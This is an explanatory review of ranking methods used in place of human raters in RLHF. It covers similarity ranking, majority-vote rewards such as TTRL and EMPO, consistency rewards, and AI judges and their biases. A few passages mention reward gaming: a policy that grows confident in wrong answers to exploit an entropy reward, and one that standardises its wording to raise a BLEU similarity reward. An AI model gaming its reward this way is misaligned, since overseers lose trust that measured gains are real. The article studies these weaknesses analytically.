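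A line of film dialogue is also a poor reference because it is only one of many natural replies. The Cornell gains therefore show that the policies' replies became more like the films' scripts. The policies might also have become better at conversation, but nobody asked people to compare the trained policies' replies with those of the competing methods.

### What did the human check find?

In a separate test, Yang and Kasneci had three crowdsourced annotators rank four answers to each question, using 100 questions chosen at random from each of the two conversation datasets. They report that the reward model put the answers in the same order as people 83.33% of the time on DailyDialog and 63.00% on Cornell. Random ordering would match 4.17% of the time. They conclude that the reward model can replace human annotation "to a significant extent".

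An exact-order agreement of 83% would be unusually high. Even if the reward model did no better than chance on the other 17% of questions, it would agree with people on about 92% of pairs, whereas human raters usually agree with each other on 73 to 77%.

The test also measured the reward model rather than TextRank. The reward model's training pairs included the deliberately damaged answers, so it could have matched the annotators largely by spotting broken sentences, which people also dislike. Yang and Kasneci don't report how well TextRank's own order matched the annotators', which they would need to know to tell whether people prefer answers that resemble the rest. They nevertheless conclude that the ranking algorithm produces human-like annotations.

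They checked the assumption behind the ranking in only one other way, by plotting GPT-2's answers to a randomly chosen SQuAD question in two dimensions. They found that most of the answers formed clusters and that the scattered ones were irrelevant or wrong. Because this check used only one question, it can't show how often the assumption holds.

The annotators agreed with one another much less than the reward model supposedly agreed with them. On DailyDialog, their kappa was 0.47 for answers chosen by clustering and 0.27 for unclustered answers. On Cornell, it was 0.19 and 0.11. (The paper reports these values multiplied by 100, as 46.67, 26.67, 18.51 and 11.11.) Yang and Kasneci take the higher figures as a sign that clustering selects more representative answers. A simpler explanation is that clustering removes near-duplicates, which are hard to rank consistently.

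### Can the agreement figures all be right?

Suppose that the reward model's order matches the first annotator's on 83.33% of the DailyDialog questions, and the second annotator's on 83.33% as well. It then differs from each of them on 16.67% of the questions, and from at least one of them on at most 33.33%. On the remaining 66.67% or more, it matches both annotators, so they must also match each other. With a chance level of 4.17%, their kappa would have to be at least

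(0.667 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042) = 0.65

The highest reported kappa is 0.47, which corresponds to two annotators giving the same order on only 49% of questions. The Cornell figures also conflict, though less severely. A 63% match with each annotator requires a kappa of at least 0.23, but the highest reported value is 0.19. Yang and Kasneci don't make this calculation, which uses only their published figures and assumes that their kappa compares whole orders and that the annotators used all 24 orders about equally often.

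One possible explanation is that they compared the reward model with a single consensus order for each question. A model can match the majority more often than it matches individual annotators, which would resolve the conflict. However, 83.33% can't be a share of 100 questions, but it is 250 out of 300, and three annotators would produce 300 rankings. A consensus order could still give 83.33% if they left out questions on which all three annotators disagreed (60 matches out of 72 questions, for example), but excluding the hardest questions would make the result less impressive.

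They may also have used different sets of answers for the two measurements. If the answers in the reward model's test were easier to rank than those behind the kappas, both figures could be correct. A different way of calculating kappa would explain less of the conflict. Kappa might measure how often two annotators put an answer in the same place out of four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.47 would then mean that the annotators agreed on 60% of places. But annotators who give identical orders on 67% of questions agree on at least 67% of places, so the DailyDialog figures would still conflict, though the Cornell figures would not.

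The percentages might even be mislabelled pairwise agreement, since 83.33% is exactly five pairs out of six. The figures would then no longer conflict, and 83% would be high but believable. But the 63% on Cornell would be only modestly better than chance, which would be 50%. The paper gives chance as 4.17%, which counts against this explanation. It doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to confirm or rule out any of the others, so the agreement figures are weak evidence that the ranker can replace people, even for the small models tested.

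### Would it work with larger models?

Yang and Kasneci acknowledge that their method needs a lot of memory and time. PPO keeps the policy, the reference model and the reward model in memory at the same time, which uses about three times as much memory as the policy alone. Training took more than twice as long as full fine-tuning. RLHF with human rankings needs the same three models, so these drawbacks aren't a reason to keep human raters.

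Their other concern, more specific to similarity ranking, is that a larger model may seldom produce stray answers, leaving no obviously bad answer to rank last. Yang and Kasneci lacked the computing power to test this, but they noticed that GPT-Neo gained less than GPT-2 and suggested that it had fewer mistakes to correct because it was larger and performed better. GPT-Neo has only about 1% more parameters, so size can't explain much, but better initial performance might.

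No independent replication appears to exist. *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024) cites the work but shares two of its authors, Yang and Kasneci. The nearest later test is in *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ranked answers by similarity on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translating into English from four languages and summarising news and medical texts.

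For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers, clustered them, and kept only the largest cluster. They scored each remaining answer by its average cosine similarity to the others in the cluster, without using TextRank. They then used the highest and lowest scorers as a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization. This method discards the stray answers that Yang and Kasneci wanted to use as bad examples, and it can still work when a model produces no stray answers.

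BLEU scores for translation rose for all six models in all four languages. Llama-8B, the strongest model before training, gained the least, between 0.4 and 0.6 points per language, while Qwen-7B gained between 0.7 and 3.8. This fits the worry that better models have less to gain, although six models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that the earlier work lacked, training models on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped. These models always did worse than those trained on the original pairs, and nearly always worse than the untrained model. The order of the answers therefore carried real information, at least as measured by automatic scores. This evaluation didn't use human raters either.

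The similarity scores were less dependable when Jiang and colleagues used them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Results were competitive on average but varied noticeably from run to run. They attribute the variation to errors in the fine detail of the ranking. A rival method that gave every answer in a cluster the same reward was much more stable.

Translation and summarisation also suit the method because a source text limits how much good answers can differ. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) argue in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that rewards drawn from a model's own outputs are inapplicable or poorly suited to open-ended instructions, such as a request for career advice.

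## When is the answer most like the others also the best one?

Agreement-based ranking assumes that good answers to a question resemble one another, while bad answers differ from the good ones and from each other. If so, the answer most like the rest is probably a good one. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same answer. Whether this is true depends heavily on the question.

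### From sums to poems

The argument for choosing the most common answer works best on questions like 17 × 24. Every correct solution gives 408, whatever method it uses, while wrong solutions can give almost any number. A forgotten carry might give 398 and a misread digit 425, so no single wrong answer appears in many samples.

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" also has a single right answer, Canberra, but most people who get it wrong say Sydney. A model that has learned the same mistake will answer Sydney again and again. TruthfulQA, an older test set, has 817 questions, mostly about misconceptions like this. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that the false answers appear frequently in training text. In the original tests, on models now long out of date, larger models tended to be less truthful.

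Newer models still share errors in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often missed the right answer.

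Career advice breaks the other half of the argument, because good answers needn't resemble each other. One might recommend retraining, another a sabbatical and a third a new role with the same employer. Suppose these three have similarities of 0.3 to one another. Two vague answers about setting goals and staying positive have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.4 to each of the specific ones. Each specific answer then has a total similarity of 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.4, and each vague one has 0.8 + 3 × 0.4, or 2.0. The vague answers come first, although they are outnumbered. (AI judges also have difficulty with equally good answers, but nothing forces them to prefer the vague one.)

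Choosing the answer most like the others probably works worst for creative tasks. If someone asks for a poem about autumn, the poem most like the others is likely to mention golden leaves and a chill in the air. Readers often value a poem for something the others lack, but a similarity ranking penalizes it for that difference. The ranking could still help catch failures, since a garbled poem would also be far from the rest, but it can't distinguish a garbled poem from an inventive one.

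### How votes add up

The mathematics behind majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. Suppose that five voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five voters are right. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68% with five voters, and to about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32% with five voters and to about 2% with 101.

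With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% are all different. The right answer only has to be more common than the most common wrong one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls the difference between their probabilities the vote margin:

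margin = p(right answer) − p(most common wrong answer)

Taking more samples helps if the correct answer is the model's most probable one and hurts if a wrong answer is more probable. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the winner of a vote among samples converges on the model's most probable answer, so accuracy on any one question tends towards either 100% or zero. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 40% of the time and Sydney 45%, a single sample has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote among many thousands of samples has almost none.

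Condorcet's result can give the wrong answer when applied to a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall, with 90% accuracy on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and each question has only one plausible wrong answer. Taking the majority of five samples raises accuracy on the first half to 99% and lowers it on the second to 16%. The average falls from 60% to 58%, and would fall to 50% with unlimited votes. Each sample is an independent draw, but all the draws for a question come from the same policy and share its misconceptions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if a shared cause makes every voter more likely wrong than right in some cases, voting fails in those cases however many voters there are.

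Such questions are common in difficult subjects. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from the science test GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME. Samples agreed strongly in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those results were wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single samples from small models with votes among 64 samples on hard science problems, and voting lowered accuracy on most of the problems. Two low-compute checks, meant to predict from a few samples which problems to vote on, didn't prevent this. The average score didn't necessarily fall, because a drop from 5% to zero on one problem is much smaller than a rise from 60% to 100% on another.

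Sampling from several models helps only if their errors differ. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), repeated samples from a single model tend to repeat its mistakes, which can make agreement a clear sign of confidence but limit accuracy. The Colombian results suggest that different models can have much the same problem.

### Training on vote counts

When a question has a short final answer, a ranker can count how many samples end in the same answer instead of using Yang and Kasneci's cosine similarities. Counting also avoids the problem that embeddings handle the word "not" poorly. Three methods from 2025 use such counts for training.

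Prasad and colleagues sample eight solutions to each problem. The vote count V(y) of a solution y is the number of samples with the same final answer as y. The solution with the most votes, y⁺, becomes the preferred half of a training pair, and the one with the fewest, y⁻, the rejected half. They discard the pair if V(y⁺) is below a threshold, which was four votes out of eight in the first round on mathematics. Each remaining pair has the weight

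w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

where k is the number of samples. If six of the eight solutions to 17 × 24 end in 408, one in 398 and one in 425, the weight is (6 − 1)/8, or 0.63. The loss is

−w · log σ(β · log[π(y⁺)/π_t(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_t(y⁻)]) − (α · w/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺)

where π is the policy, π_t is its copy from the start of the round, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred solution, and α and β are fixed settings. The first term is the Direct Preference Optimization loss, which makes the preferred solution more probable relative to the rejected one. The second raises the probability of the preferred solution directly. The weight preserves some of the information that Yang and Kasneci's pairs discard, since close votes count for less. Without it, accuracy after two rounds was about one point lower.

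After two rounds of training on pairs chosen by vote, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 14.5% to 19.7% on the harder MATH set. Training on pairs chosen with the true answers gave 64.3% and 20.3%. Training on pairs chosen by an existing reward model gave lower accuracy than the vote on both sets.

Raising the threshold leaves fewer but more reliable pairs. On MATH, a threshold of 10% of the votes left 6,700 pairs, and the preferred solution was correct 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one. At 50%, there were 1,800 pairs and the difference was 57 points. At 70%, the difference was 68 points, but only about 700 pairs remained and the trained policy was worse. A threshold removes questions on which the sampled answers vary widely, but it keeps a question on which seven of eight samples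 give the same wrong answer, and the weight makes that pair count heavily.

Prasad and colleagues also measured the association between vote counts and correctness, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.68 for MATH, 0.80 for GSM8K and 0.92 for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Easy questions can't explain the high ZebraLogic figure, because the untrained model solved only 12% of the puzzles. A more likely reason is that each answer is a whole table of names and attributes, and two wrong tables seldom match in every cell.

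Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the majority-vote reward during training in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains the policy on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the method samples 64 answers and takes the most common final answer, a*, as the label. The reward r(y) is 1 if the final answer of y is a* and 0 otherwise. The policy then trains on 32 of the samples with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each sample's reward with the average for its group.

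The gains were large in mathematics. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, even though the vote found the right answer to only 37% of the questions at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit", in which the label is wrong but a sample with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The untrained model's errors were so scattered that its most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of samples, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

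The 92% overstates how good the reward is, though. Suppose that 10 of the 64 samples share a wrong answer, 4 are right and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. Those 50 correctly get a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But the only samples rewarded are the 10 that share the wrong answer, and training on this question alone would teach the policy that answer. Training helps only if the questions with correct labels outweigh such cases, as they evidently did on AIME.

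On GPQA, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Across the six models in the main experiment, changes on GPQA ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points, compared with +7.0 to +40.3 on the mathematics set MATH-500. GPQA is multiple-choice with four options, so wrong answers can be spread over only three. The model also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its answers gave the vote little information about which option was correct.

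The third method is EMPO, or entropy-minimized policy optimization, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. It groups the samples into clusters with the same meaning, and the reward is the share of samples in an answer's cluster:

r(y) = |C(y)| / G

where |C(y)| is the size of the cluster containing y and G is the number of samples. If seven samples form clusters of four, two and one, their rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, whereas a majority vote would give 1, 0 and 0. Runners-up therefore earn something, but larger clusters still gain at the expense of smaller ones. The name refers to semantic entropy,

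H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c. It is zero when every sample means the same thing and rises as meanings spread out. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this reward by becoming confident in wrong answers. They skip questions with very high entropy, where the answers are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where further training risks overconfidence.

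The table compares the three methods with training on the true answers. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Method and model | Test | Before | After | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, Llama-3 8B | GSM8K | 41.2% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, Llama-3 8B | MATH | 14.5% | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | not given |
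| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | not given |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics tests | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 15.9% | 28.8% | 33.8% |

### How much did the votes teach?

Some of these gains probably come from learning how to answer a test rather than from better reasoning. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.9% on GPQA, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 32.1% to 46.8%, most of the way to EMPO's 50.1%.

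A model's score before training also depends on how researchers run the test. Zuo and colleagues report 32.7% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before training, while Zhang and colleagues report 52.2% for the same model on MATH problems, using a different prompt and sampling method. Both groups report 73.0% after training, so the improvement is about 40 points from the first starting score and 21 from the second.

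Zhang and colleagues themselves doubt that EMPO teaches new reasoning skills. When they allowed many attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the untrained model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. They conclude that training mainly makes a model choose more consistently among the approaches it already has. This helps when the model's usual approach is right, but the same reward can also entrench an error. Longer training on majority votes has sometimes ended in collapse.

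All three methods also depend on short answers. EMPO comes closest to handling free text because it trains on questions from physics, economics and other subjects, and uses a small language model to decide whether two answers mean the same. But it compares only the final answers that the policy puts in a box, not the reasoning, and its tests outside mathematics were multiple-choice. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) review ten such methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting.

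### Can embeddings replace the vote?

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, extend voting to longer texts. Their method turns each sample into a vector, clusters the vectors, and returns the sample nearest the centre of the largest cluster. They used it to select answers, not to train a policy. With 256 samples per question, it had these effects compared with choosing at random:

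- On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 63.9% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 84.5% to 89.9% for Qwen 3-8B.
- On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it rose from 66.0% to 70.1% and from 83.5% to 88.1%.
- On news summaries, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 29.2 to 30.0 and from 27.8 to 28.2. For the larger Qwen 32B, it didn't rise at all.

The benefit was smallest on summarization, the task that most resembles ordinary writing. ROUGE may partly explain this, since it gives good paraphrases low scores. Ontalvilla and colleagues also suggest that the sampled summaries were too similar for selection to matter much. They didn't test dialogue or longer writing.

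Majority voting worked better than the embedding method where answers could be counted exactly. On MATH-500, a majority vote among 256 Llama answers was right 71.9% of the time. The embedding method was right 69.2% of the time when applied to the final answers alone, and 63.9% when applied to complete solutions. Two solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, and the embedding method treats the difference in route as disagreement.

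Another of their experiments comes close to directly testing Yang and Kasneci's ranking. Without clustering, they selected the sample nearest to the centre of all the vectors and compared it with the one farthest away. For vectors of equal length, the sample closest in angle to the centre also has the highest total similarity. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Samples | Nearest the centre | Random | Farthest from the centre |
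|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4 | 57.5% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 256 | 63.9% | 52.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 4 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 256 | 85.3% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

For Qwen, the stronger model, the most central of 256 samples was barely better than a random one, but the least central was ten points worse. Similarity was more useful for finding bad solutions than for finding the best one. This supports Yang and Kasneci's use of stray answers as bad examples, at least in mathematics, but gives much less reason to trust the order of the remaining answers. With only four samples, the number that Yang and Kasneci's human raters ranked, Qwen's most central solution would be just three points more accurate than its least central.

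Ontalvilla and colleagues describe the overall centre as nearly as good a guide as their clusters. This is true for Llama, but with 256 Qwen samples the clusters gave 89.9% and the overall centre 85.3%. The average of several groups can lie between them, near a sample that represents none of them well.

### Do people see the same similarities?

An embedding can also give a wrong measure of how alike two answers are. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate the similarity of pairs of answers on a six-point scale, with at least five people rating each distinct pair. The answers came from three language models, which each answered about a third of 100 prompts ten times. The researchers then calculated how well four automatic measures, including BLEU and the embedding model Universal Sentence Encoder, reproduced the order of similarity given by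 the human ratings.

Over all pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.75, with the embedding model highest. Agreement was usually lower on real users' prompts than on questions about a short story. For Llama's answers, the embedding model's correlation was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the real prompts. The answers averaged about 53 tokens and the prompts excluded programming, so agreement could be lower still on longer answers.

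Wu and colleagues also averaged each answer's similarity to the other nine, which is the total similarity from the earlier graphs divided by nine. On this measure, the embedding model's correlation with people was about 0.8, but that figure appears to pool answers from different prompts. Answers to "Where was the first modern Olympic Game?" will all resemble each other, while answers to an open question will vary, and any reasonable measure can detect that difference. A ranker has the harder task of ordering ten answers to a single prompt.

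The participants rated whether two answers meant the same thing, not whether either answer was good. Wu and colleagues argue that consistency may help predict accuracy but is a separate property.

For some purposes, consistency is worth having in itself. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a bank customer who asks "How do I close my savings account?" and another who asks how to shut one down. They should get the same instructions. The system in the paper looks up documents before answering, and small changes in wording can change which documents it finds.

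To make it more consistent, the researchers write n versions of each question and sample g answers to each version. The reward for answer j to version i is its average similarity to the answers to all the other versions:

r(i, j) = [1 / ((n − 1) · g)] · Σ sim(answer j to version i, answer m to version u)

The sum runs over every other version u and every answer m to it. With five versions and six answers each, every answer is compared with 24 others, which makes 720 comparisons per question. To reduce this number, the researchers compare each answer with a random selection of the others.

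They report more consistent answers with no loss of accuracy. On questions with short answers, however, the reward also included a term for matching the true answer, so the accuracy wasn't due to similarity alone. On questions with long answers, they trained only on similarity, measured with BLEU. Before training, answers to reworded questions from one such dataset scored only 8.6 out of 100 on BLEU, but 62.8 with an AI judge that compared their information. A policy could therefore earn more reward by standardising its wording without making its information more consistent.

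The paper warns that more consistent long answers are not always more accurate. A system that gives every customer the same wrong or generic instructions gets a higher similarity reward than one that gives customers different instructions that all work.

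## How often do AI judges agree with human raters?

Ranking answers by similarity puts a correct answer last if the others share a mistake. An AI judge can avoid this because it assesses the content of each answer. For example, a judge that has learned why Europe has summers can rank the only correct explanation first. It may still rank answers differently from people. On everyday requests, recent judges have agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another, but on one kind of expert judgement they have done little better than guessing.

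### From a judge's output to a ranking

Chen, Wang and colleagues study biased judges in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). Their procedure is much the same as that of Lee and colleagues, except that the judge replies "A" or "B" instead of "1" or "2". Suppose A is the list of five concrete career ideas, B is the list of five vague ones, and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

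The judge then sees the same answers in the opposite order. If the concrete list now gets only 0.55, its average is 0.65. Chen and colleagues simply declare the answer with the higher average the winner. RLAIF can instead keep the 0.65 as a soft label and train the reward model on this loss:

−0.65 · log σ(r(concrete) − r(vague)) − 0.35 · log σ(r(vague) − r(concrete))

The loss is smallest when the concrete list scores 0.62 points higher. With a hard label, which just counts the concrete list as the winner, the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels therefore record that a pair was close, provided the judge's probabilities are realistic.

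Ranking four answers this way takes twelve calls to the judge, two for each of the six pairs. Adding up each answer's average probabilities against the other three gives the ranking. Scoring the answers one at a time takes only four calls, but small differences between scores are unreliable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The two judges' overall scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average and were identical only 17% of the time.

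### Agreement in recent studies

The best-known evidence that AI judges can replace human raters comes from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations from 2023. According to figures quoted by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on 80 to 85% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (81 to 82%). Both GPT-4 and the models whose answers it compared are now several generations old.

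Newer figures for agreement vary a lot with the question asked. Chen and colleagues asked which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, and Yang and colleagues asked whether two answers were equally good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked which of two proposals for AI safety research was better.

| Study | Material | AI judge | Human raters | Human-human agreement | AI-human agreement |
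|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models | Majority of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 74% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 answers to 100 questions | Average of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 experts | Kappa of 0.64 | 79.8% |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of research proposals | Claude Fable 5 | 10 researchers | 77% (estimate) | 60% |

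The 74% is close to the 76% agreement that Banerjee and colleagues found between a person and an AI judge, and to the usual rate of agreement between people. It's less impressive after accounting for chance. One of the two Llama models was much larger than the other, and people preferred its answers 63% of the time, so a judge that always chose the larger model would have agreed with people on 63% of pairs. The AI panel chose the larger model 66% of the time, which makes chance agreement 54% and kappa about 0.43. With 100 pairs, the 74% also has a margin of error of about nine points.

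The panel's 66% and the raters' 63% are only three percentage points apart, but the panel and the raters disagreed on about a quarter of the individual pairs. The percentages are close because disagreements in opposite directions nearly cancelled. That is fine for deciding which model is better overall, but a reward model learns from the individual pairs.

The 79.8% is the share of answer pairs on which the experts and the AI judges agreed about whether the two answers were equally good. The experts sorted ten answers to each question into groups of about equal quality. Yang and colleagues counted a pair as a match if the experts and the judges both treated the two answers as equal, or both treated them as unequal. A pair could match even if the experts and the judges preferred different answers, so this isn't pairwise agreement in the usual sense. The result is still respectable, because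 the researchers chose difficult cases, with scores at most half a point apart. But they compare it directly with MT-Bench's figures, which isn't valid because those measure which answer people prefer.

### When several answers are about equally good

Many requests have no single best answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for slogans, product descriptions and metaphors. They gathered 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people independently rating each answer or choosing between each pair. Scores from language models, reward models and AI judges all matched human ratings less closely when answers were similar in overall quality but raters' preferences differed.

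With 25 raters, it is possible to distinguish disagreement among the raters from error by the judge. If 23 of them prefer one answer, a judge that makes the same choice agrees with 92% of the raters. If they split 13 to 12, even the best possible judge agrees with only 52%, and the useful output is a soft label near 0.52, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08 points. A judge that reported 0.90 would still side with the majority, so its pairwise agreement would not fall, but it would train the reward model to produce a gap of 2.2 points. The reward model would score the answer that nearly half of the raters preferred as clearly worse.

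*Artificial Hivemind* also gives a reason to expect many close pairs in RLHF. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Nearly all of the models' metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

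Some of this similarity reflects the shared topic, since all the answers respond to the same request. Randomly paired answers had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but the paper notes that this isn't a matched baseline. Still, a judge ranking four samples from one policy may well have to choose between four very similar answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that people also agree less when both summaries come from one trained policy.

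### Ranking research proposals

Baig and colleagues tested AI judges on a task where expertise matters and nobody can look up the answer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question. They scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

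Before the discussions, researchers agreed with those outside their pair on 53% of comparisons. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68%. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

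The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. On a test this small, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was at the upper edge of that range and the order of the other models means little. The true range is wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Models that do well on other tasks aren't necessarily good judges. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

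The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers behind the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model worked alone. More thinking helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only one of the five models Baig and colleagues tested at different effort settings that improved at both comparing pairs and scoring single proposals. Worked examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples for shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

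The models made one systematic error. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven their choice, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

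Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5's accuracy was 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, the model was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, where random guessing would average nine. The model was evidently distinguishing those proposals by a quality that the researchers were trying to ignore. In ordinary RLHF, where raters usually want the answer to address the prompt, judging by that quality might do no harm.

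The researchers' disagreements with each other show how much room there is for a better judge to improve. In about 17% of cases, one of them had misread a proposal, which a careful judge could avoid. In 23%, they made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More knowledge might settle some of the factual disputes, but it can't determine how much novelty should count.

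### Measuring a judge's biases

Position bias is the easiest to isolate because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality, so any change in the judge's probabilities must come from the order. In *TASTE*, the swap moved models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.70 when it appears first and 0.45 when it appears second, the average is 0.575, a weak preference for that answer. The preference would look stronger from the first order alone and reversed from the second alone.

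Averaging a judge's scores over both answer orders removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't help a judge that can't tell which answer is better. If a judge gives 0.62 to whichever answer comes first, both answers average 0.50. Baig and colleagues found that models whose scores shifted more with answer order tended to be less accurate, even when accuracy was measured after averaging. A large shift is therefore a warning that the judge can't tell the answers apart.

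Length is harder to separate from quality. Yang and colleagues describe length bias as giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing of substance. But extra text often does add something, and in Chang and colleagues' data, always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time. A judge that chooses the longer answer in 65% of pairs might therefore have no length bias.

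A cleaner test would pad an answer with repetition and ask the judge to compare it with the original. Any preference for the padded version would be an error. Another test would compare how often the judge and human raters choose the longer answer on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues instead limited the length of the answers, which reduces the effect of a preference for longer answers but doesn't measure it.

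Preference for a model's own answers, or self-preference, has the most careful measurements. The obvious method is to count how often a judge chooses its own answers over another model's, but a good model should often win. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the verdict of their three-model panel. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and b is the judge's extra liking for its own, their measure is the average of

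σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's loss. If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.4, the judge chooses its own 60% of the time instead of 50%, a bias of 10 points.

This correction can reverse the conclusion. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of wins against those of Llama-3.1-70B, but the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with those of the Llama model, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, would suggest mild self-preference instead.

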